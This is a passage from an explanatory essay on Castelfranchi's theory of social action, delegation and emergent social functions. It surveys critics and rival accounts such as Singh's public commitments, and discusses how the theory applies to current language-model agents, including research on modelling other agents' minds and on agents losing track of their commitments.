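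An example from Grosz and Hunsberger suggests that goals about one another are not enough to hold a group together. Two friends intend to make dinner together tonight, but one settles on Martha's house and the other on Larry's. Each may want the other to succeed, and they still end up at different houses. Grosz and Hunsberger therefore allow members to change an intention about the group's activity only in accordance with a group decision. A theory like Castelfranchi's needs some such rule too, either as part of what members commit themselves to or as a form of coordination.

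### Effects that nobody intended

The people in these examples know that they are doing something together. Castelfranchi thinks that much of social life happens without this knowledge, and in *For a science of layered mechanisms* he insists that society is not teamwork. He takes the problem from Adam Smith, who wrote that an invisible hand leads individuals to promote an end that was no part of their intention, and he wants to explain how this happens.

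His response to Macy contains a five-step answer. He mentions the division of labor as the kind of thing it should explain, and a variant of the translation example, in which A knows a little Italian, can show how:

1. The agents act intentionally, on the basis of their beliefs. A believes that B translates better, so it gives B every translation and spends its own time programming.
2. Their actions have an effect that they don't intend. B gets better at translating, and A forgets its Italian.
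3. The effect strengthens the beliefs or goals that led to the actions. A is now even more convinced that B is the better translator.
4. This makes the same behavior more likely in similar circumstances. A sends B the next manual without a second thought.
5. The effect is no longer an accident. A and B go on specialising partly because of what their earlier specialising did, although neither of them aims at it.

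Castelfranchi calls this kind of effect a function of the behavior. In the example, A has also become dependent on B, though neither planned it. In the 1998 abstract, Castelfranchi promises to explain how such a dependence structure emerges without the participants' awareness and how it then feeds back on them.

A function in this sense may benefit nobody. One of Castelfranchi's examples is littering. Someone who sees litter in a park may conclude that nobody cares about the place and drop some more, which gives the next visitor the same impression. Castelfranchi also rejects the idea, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that an unplanned order is the best one possible. He thinks such orders systematically favor powerful agents.

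The loop can explain an action by its effects without putting the cause after its result, because the effects of earlier actions explain later ones. A subtler difficulty, for which Castelfranchi cites the social theorist Jon Elster, is that specialising becomes an ordinary intention if A notices its benefits and continues for their sake. The loop must therefore change A's beliefs without A understanding the whole process. This is possible here because A can see that B translates well without realising that A's own requests are part of the reason.

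The weak points are steps 3 and 4. Castelfranchi suggests that a form of reinforcement learning could act on beliefs and goals, but he gives no rule for how much an effect strengthens a belief. He calls the model a sketch and hopes computer simulations of agents with minds will fill it in.

### Does the mind do any work in the loop?

Macy accepted that intentional actions can have functions nobody is aware of. But he added that if unintended consequences select a behavior, what the agent had in mind may not matter. The agent's reasons might even be made up afterwards. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2018), in *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices*, cite evidence that favors Macy in at least one area. A review of many studies found that habit predicts car use better than attitudes, norms or values do.

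Castelfranchi concedes in a footnote that one could regard beliefs and goals as a complex and flexible kind of rule, with beliefs as the condition and goals as the action. He insists only that a theory of cooperation must analyse them. Agents that act on beliefs should still respond differently to news from agents that act out of habit. Suppose A hears that B's recent translations are full of mistakes. If A sends work to B out of habit, it will probably continue until it has had some bad experiences of its own. If it does so because it believes B is the best translator, the report may end the arrangement at once. Most likely some practices rest on habit and others on beliefs.

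Castelfranchi argues that people serve social functions through carefully planned actions as well as habits. He therefore rejects a compromise in which each agent has a deliberating part and a habitual part, and social functions arise only from the habits. For example, a defense lawyer may privately want the client convicted, which conflicts with the function of the job, but still plan a good defense to advance their career. The lawyer's deliberate actions then serve the court's purpose, even though that purpose isn't the lawyer's motive.

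Binmore accepted individual action as the foundation but saw no need for a separate theory of social facts. He regarded them as conventions for settling on one of many possible equilibria, states in which no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. Castelfranchi later answered that an equilibrium is not enough for a social order, which must also reproduce itself by shaping the beliefs and goals of the agents who maintain it. In the translation example, the arrangement lasts because it keeps making A a worse translator and B a better one, not just because neither would gain by switching jobs today.

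James Doran, who studied artificial societies and sat on the same panel, pointed out that in a computer model each level may be fully determined by the one below. If so, a complete description of all the agents and their surroundings leaves nothing about the society undescribed. Castelfranchi can agree and still want to keep social patterns as a concept while grounding them in individual minds. Chemists still use the concept of valence, an atom's capacity to form bonds, even though they have explained it through the particles in the atom. "Minds are not enough" then means that the pattern need not be in any member's mind, so a list of what the members believe and want would not include it.

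### Immergence

In emergence, individual actions produce a social pattern. Castelfranchi calls the return effect, in which the pattern changes individuals' minds and behavior, "immergence". He refers to it as "the way-down" in the article's abstract and uses the word "immergence" in his contribution to the 1998 panel, where he said that the effect can either reproduce the pattern or create a new one.

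*For a science of layered mechanisms* describes two ways a collective pattern can affect the agents who produce it. They can learn from it, as when A's experience with B strengthens A's belief that B is the better translator. They can also come to understand the pattern and react to it. For example, A may decide that translation is B's job and refuse to do any, even when B is ill. Or B may notice that A can no longer manage alone and raise its price, so that A starts learning Italian again and the division of labor breaks down. Castelfranchi uses the term "cognitive emergence" for agents becoming partly aware of their collective effects, which he notes molecules and insects can't do.

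Some patterns persist only if people recognise them. A norm works as a norm because people know that it exists and applies to them. Other patterns depend on people not understanding them too well. Castelfranchi's example is the role of consumer, which people would no longer play well if they realised how marketing creates their needs.

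## Who has used or disputed the paper, and does it fit today's AI agents?

Citations of the 1997 conference version and the 1998 journal version are counted separately. In February 2025, PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive that tracks citations, listed 25 for the journal article, but it mainly covers philosophy and neighbouring fields and leaves out much of computer science. In March 2026, the *Cristiano Castelfranchi* page on the ranking site AcademicInfluence.com listed 506 for the conference version and 88 for the journal article, which it misdates to 2003. The site is not a scholarly database, and some works may count towards both totals. On its figures, the conference version is Castelfranchi's third most cited work, after the book *Cognitive and Social Action* (634) and a 1998 paper on trust (621).

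In November 2025 PhilArchive listed 21 works that cite the article, five of them in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal that published it. The rest come from logic, philosophy, the behavioral sciences and more distant fields, including a business ethics paper on why employees share know-how and an essay on AI and the image of God. Castelfranchi is an author of five of the 21. Three appeared together in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and may reflect a single citation, because that journal prints one reference list for an article and its commentaries. The latest two are from 2023, and none of the 21 has language models in its title.

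Several of these works develop one step of the theory. Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor (2016) developed a formal logic of social influence, with operators that express how one agent's choice changes what is rational for another to choose. For example, if A offers B a program in return for a translation, B may have good reason to do a translation it would otherwise have refused. Gonçalo Pereira and colleagues (2016) built social power into how cognitive agents make decisions. Luca Tummolini and colleagues (2013), including Castelfranchi and Conte, argued that conventions create obligations because people come to rely on one another's regular behavior. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, whose theory of group plans is a rival to Castelfranchi's, also cited the article in a 2002 paper on social norms.

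### Works that start from his other texts

Some closely related papers cite Castelfranchi's other work but not this article. In *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, d'Inverno and Luck start from a 1996 chapter by Castelfranchi and Conte on how society is "implemented in the minds of social agents". They distinguish a social agent, which interacts with others, from a sociological agent, which has a model of the relationships around it. They argue that an agent needs such a model to interact well with others.

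D'Inverno and Luck's model records who is using what, and for whose goal. Suppose agent A wants to convert its manual to another format with a program on the shared server. In this model, A owns the program if every chain of use that includes it either starts with A or passes through A before reaching the program. A can then change how the program runs without disrupting anyone else's work. If agent B is also using the program for a purpose of its own, A does not own it and has to persuade B to share it, take it without permission or find another way.

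This definition addresses an objection to earlier work. Researchers had used Castelfranchi's theory of dependence to build social dependence networks, which map who needs whom for what. d'Inverno and Luck argued that these networks left it unclear what counts as an "owned resource". This matters because an agent that wrongly counts a shared program as its own will overlook its dependence on the other users.

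They also thought the networks focused on problems and neglected solutions, so they gave agents ways to compare plans. A self-sufficient plan needs only the agent itself, things it owns, and objects nobody is using. If no such plan exists, the agent can look for the plan that requires the fewest others to act (the "least-direct-fuss" plan) or the plan that disturbs the fewest others (the "least-fuss" plan). These can differ. If A asks C to convert the manual by hand, only C has to act and nobody loses a tool. Taking over a program that B and D are using would disturb both of them, though neither would have to act for A.

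d'Inverno and Luck tested none of this in a working system. Their model also records that one agent has adopted another's goal but not why, so it can't distinguish a friend from a trading partner, as Castelfranchi's theory does.

Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, criticised Castelfranchi more directly. They wanted to extend the BDI model, which they found solipsistic because its agents' attitudes all arise from within. Castelfranchi had proposed social commitment as a remedy in a 1995 paper, but Panzarasa and colleagues thought it covered too little, for three reasons:

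- An agent can change its mind because another persuades it, without having been committed to the other beforehand.
- A role can give an agent goals before there is anyone to be committed to. A new secretary may adopt the goal of meeting the boss's requests while the post of boss is still vacant.
- An agent can take over another's goal without the other noticing.

The first and third objections are right about social commitment, but not about Castelfranchi's theory as a whole, which treats persuasion as influence and unnoticed help as goal adoption. The second objection adds more because it concerns roles, which Panzarasa and colleagues define as sets of beliefs, goals and intentions that an agent may take on with a position. An organisation can therefore shape its members' minds through positions that exist before anyone fills them.

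Panzarasa and colleagues tried out the theory in a simulated sale of a firm. A seller offers shares to many small investors and to one active investor who wants control. In one strategy, the seller deals with the small investors first and then only names a price to the active investor. In another, it also gives the active investor its reasons, such as the price the others have agreed to. A seller that made few concessions earned little if it gave no reasons, but giving reasons let it bargain harder and earn more. However, they expected an investor who hears reasons to be readier to accept, so the simulation explores how much persuasion is worth if it works, and can't show that real investors respond that way.

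### Responsibility and routine

Castelfranchi's conditions for weak delegation concern only what A believes and wants, so they do not settle what happens to A's responsibility when it hands a task to B, or who must answer for a bad translation. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, base their account on responsibility, drawing on the philosopher Charles Hamblin's work on commands and the logician Brian Chellas's work on action.

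In a simplified version of their notation, S(x, p) means that agent x is responsible for bringing about the state of affairs p, and T(x, α) means that x is responsible for carrying out the action α. This resembles the difference between asking for an Italian manual and prescribing the steps. If A gets B to do the translation α, one can write S(A, T(B, α)), meaning that A is responsible for B's being responsible for α. Two things follow:

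S(A, T(B, α)) → T(B, α)

S(A, T(B, α)) → T(A, α)

The first rule makes B responsible for the translation, and the second makes A responsible too. Norman and Reed take the second rule from Chellas, who based it on an old legal principle that whoever acts through another acts himself. A therefore cannot get rid of its responsibility by delegating. Logicians who use Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff's system cannot accept this rule, because in that system it is never true that one agent brings it about that a different agent brings something about.

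The operators do not represent what A or B believes or wants. This makes the logic useful for checking whether agents have followed a protocol and for finding out who contributed to a failure, two purposes Norman and Reed mention. It also makes their notion of delegation narrower than Castelfranchi's. For them, delegation transfers responsibility, often through a message. If A waits for a translation that B is making anyway, A has delegated in Castelfranchi's weak sense without transferring any responsibility to B.

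Models of social practices start from routines such as commuting, greeting or holding a meeting. Mercuur and colleagues based theirs on the work of sociologists including Andreas Reckwitz, who locates social life in shared practices rather than in a shared mental world or an extra layer of joint intentions. Reckwitz and Castelfranchi both reject the shared-mind view, but only Castelfranchi replaces it with individuals' goals about one another.

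On this approach, showering is a social practice even though people mostly do it alone, because many people do it in similar ways and attach similar meanings to it. Mercuur and colleagues add that people learn the standard indirectly, from remarks, sighs and sniffs. For Castelfranchi, showering would be a social action only if the person took others' minds into account, for example to avoid disgusting a colleague.

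Mercuur and colleagues illustrate their model with a story that still relies on reasoning about another person's mind. Bob usually drives his children to school, then drives on to work. One day the children are away, and Alice suggests the train because she believes Bob will reconsider without the school run. He agrees to take it, since he has no habit for this situation and has begun to care about the environment. Routine explains why Bob normally drives, but Alice's success depends on her beliefs about what he wants. Mercuur and colleagues checked that they could implement the model in software, but left testing whether it explains behavior for later.

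### Commitments that anyone can check

The main rival approach rejects defining agents' interactions by what is in their minds. The standard languages for communication between agents in the late 1990s used such definitions. An agent that informed another of something was supposed to believe it and to intend the other to believe it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can check whether agents follow such a rule in an open system, where different owners build the agents and keep the code private. If B tells A that the translation is finished, A can look in the folder, but it can't check whether B believed what it said. Some agents may not have anything that corresponds to a belief.

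Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When B sends A the message "I will deliver the translation by Friday", B becomes the debtor and A the creditor of a commitment with a condition that both can check. B discharges the commitment by delivering the translation. A can also release B from it, or B can cancel it, perhaps with a penalty. A third party who sees the messages and the delivery can work out who owes what without knowing how either agent works internally.

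The two approaches overlap more than this contrast suggests. Castelfranchi too distinguished social commitment from private intention, and held that a commitment gives A a claim on B. The approaches differ most clearly over insincere promises. Suppose B promises the translation but never means to produce it. In the contract Falcone and Castelfranchi describe, both agents believe that B intends to do the work. Taken literally, this means there is no such contract, because B doesn't believe it. On the public definition, B is committed as soon as it sends the message. That is surely better for a marketplace, which could not enforce promises if agents could escape them by proving that they had lied.

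In a later book chapter, Castelfranchi again set out to show why agents need mind-reading and goals about one another's minds, and why even social networks depend on minds. The chapter's summary restates his position but does not answer Singh.

Conte gives a better answer, though she was writing about software assistants, not Singh. She observed that people trust others even without strict control over them, relying on beliefs about them. Besides ability and intention, which Falcone and Castelfranchi include in trust, she listed the beliefs that the other agent has adopted the goal and will keep its commitment. A public record is good evidence of ability and reliability, but A has to choose a translator before it knows how this job will turn out.

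Singh's defenders can say that a record is enough for this choice as well, and it is as long as circumstances stay the same. If B has delivered 48 translations out of 50, A can rely on it without a theory of its mind. But if a rival now offers B twice as much for its time, A can't tell from the record whether B will deliver, and has to consider what B wants.

Public commitments also need conditions that people can state in advance. "Deliver an Italian text by Friday" is easy to check, but agents often have to delegate open-ended tasks that are harder to check, such as "update the translation whenever necessary." Singh's objection is therefore very strong when someone has to judge whether an agent broke a commitment, but much weaker against Castelfranchi's account of how agents choose partners and work out what a partner needs.

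### Conte's predictions

In 1999, Conte predicted that software agents serving users would increasingly provide overhelp, which means going beyond the explicit request. Conte also predicted that agents, whether they compete or cooperate, would need to be good at dealing with whole groups as well as single partners. This includes recognising a group's conventions and obligations and deciding whether to comply.

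Overhelp requires an assistant to know about goals that its user has not mentioned. An assistant that doesn't know about a birthday party at home, for example, may book the cheapest flight and make its user miss the party. Conte saw that an assistant must also judge which of the user's conflicting interests comes first. She found it paradoxical that people wanted the assistants of her day to be more autonomous, while developers responded to the resulting problems by limiting their autonomy.

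Assistants have since become much more autonomous, and the paradox persists. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes agents that choose their own tools, run commands and manage long conversations, often with minimal human oversight. The paper offers developers 12 reusable patterns for controlling such agents. One restricts the files, commands and websites an agent may use, another caps what it may spend on model calls, and a third records every action. Yu notes that the first two reduce the agent's capability. Conte was therefore right about the direction of development, but greater autonomy does not show that agents judge users' unstated interests well.

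Yu also draws agent systems as networks of actors that depend on one another. The user depends on the agent to get tasks done, and the agent depends on a model provider for its reasoning. Yu takes this idea of dependence from i*, a modelling language for working out what a software system must do, so its resemblance to Castelfranchi's idea is not evidence that Castelfranchi influenced Yu.

Conte supported her second prediction with the example of a market. Traders compete for partners, but each needs the market to survive and others to pass on its good reputation, so even competitors have a collective goal. She went too far in claiming that the result depends on every member, since most markets survive the loss of one trader. But an agent that ignores the group can get into trouble. Conte mentions BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that several CD stores banned, possibly because its aims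 did not benefit any particular store.

De Domenico (2026), in *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, expects that understanding how agents interact will be as important as improving what each can do alone. This supports Conte's view of what the field needs, but it does not show that agents have acquired the abilities she had in mind.

### Language-model agents

In the agents Yu describes, a large language model decides what to do next and can use tools to do it. Castelfranchi co-wrote a position paper about such agents, *The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, 2024). He and his colleagues complain that people who build them increasingly ignore concepts such as belief and goal, because they can get agent-like behavior without them. They call this attitude eliminativism, the idea that higher-level concepts become unnecessary once one understands the lower level.

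Their alternative is named after the shape of the internet, where many applications at the top and many network technologies at the bottom connect through one narrow layer, the Internet Protocol. Ricci and colleagues want a similar layer between people and agents, made of wishes, plans, constraints, explanations and facts. A user might express the wish for an Italian manual and the constraint that the text must not leave the company. The agent would reply with a plan and, if necessary, an explanation, and the user would not need to know whether a language model or a BDI program produced them. Ricci and colleagues leave open how to build the layer.

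Ricci and colleagues mostly argue that engineers and users think in terms of goals and plans, and so need these terms to design, understand and control agents. That could be true even if the agents cooperated well without representing anyone's goals. Castelfranchi's claim (b), that important levels of cooperation require minds, is about the agents themselves. Ricci and colleagues come closer to that claim when they call ascribing mental states to others fundamental to collaboration, and when they object that language-model agents just exchange prompts, with no account of the beliefs and plans behind a message. They offer no experiment on either point.

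Other researchers have built reasoning about minds into language-model agents. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) surveys several of these designs. In one family, a speaker considers how a listener will interpret a sentence before saying it, and the listener considers why the speaker chose it. One such system, by Liu and colleagues, did better in human evaluations than the baselines and versions of itself with parts removed. Other designs use a language model to estimate an agent's beliefs or desires from what the agent has seen and done.

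In Castelfranchi's terms, a speaker performs a strong social action when it chooses its words to change what a listener believes. Liu and colleagues' result is some evidence that this kind of reasoning helps agents communicate. But the designers built the reasoning into the system, so the result does not show that a language model would reason this way unprompted, or that agents need to do so to cooperate.

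*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer assumptions about minds. A language model takes observations of an agent's behavior and writes a program that would reproduce it. The method does not assume that the agent is trying to maximise a reward, so it can capture everyday routines that don't maximise one. For B, the program might be as simple as "when a manual arrives, translate it and put it in A's folder".

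If such programs predict well, an agent can anticipate and coordinate with others while attributing very little to their minds. That would weaken claim (b), at least for familiar situations. However, these programs can still represent goals, because a program can contain a variable for what B wants. To test whether a predictor represents B's goal, one could keep B's past behavior the same and change only what A learns about B. Suppose A learns that B translated manuals only to get A's programs and now has all the programs it needs. A predictor that represents B's goal should predict that the translations will stop, while the simple routine would predict another one.

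Current agents seem to be weak at keeping commitments. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) reports that role instructions, memory and planning can make a language-model agent fluent from one turn to the next while it still loses track of obligations, commitments and physical facts. For example, an agent might promise a translation by Friday, answer twenty more messages sensibly, and never return to the promise. The experiments were small pilots, so they don't establish how often agents fail in this way.

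The proposed remedy, EpisodeSim, treats the whole social episode as the unit, rather than the single reply. It keeps an explicit record across turns of details such as who has just spoken, who owes an answer, and which object someone is handling. The diagnosis fits Castelfranchi's claim (c) that communication and agreement are not enough for cooperation. The remedy is closer to Singh's approach, because an explicit list of obligations can hold B to its promise whatever B's language model represents about A. But with only a list, B would also keep translating the manual after A had lost interest in it, unless A released B or B noticed the change.
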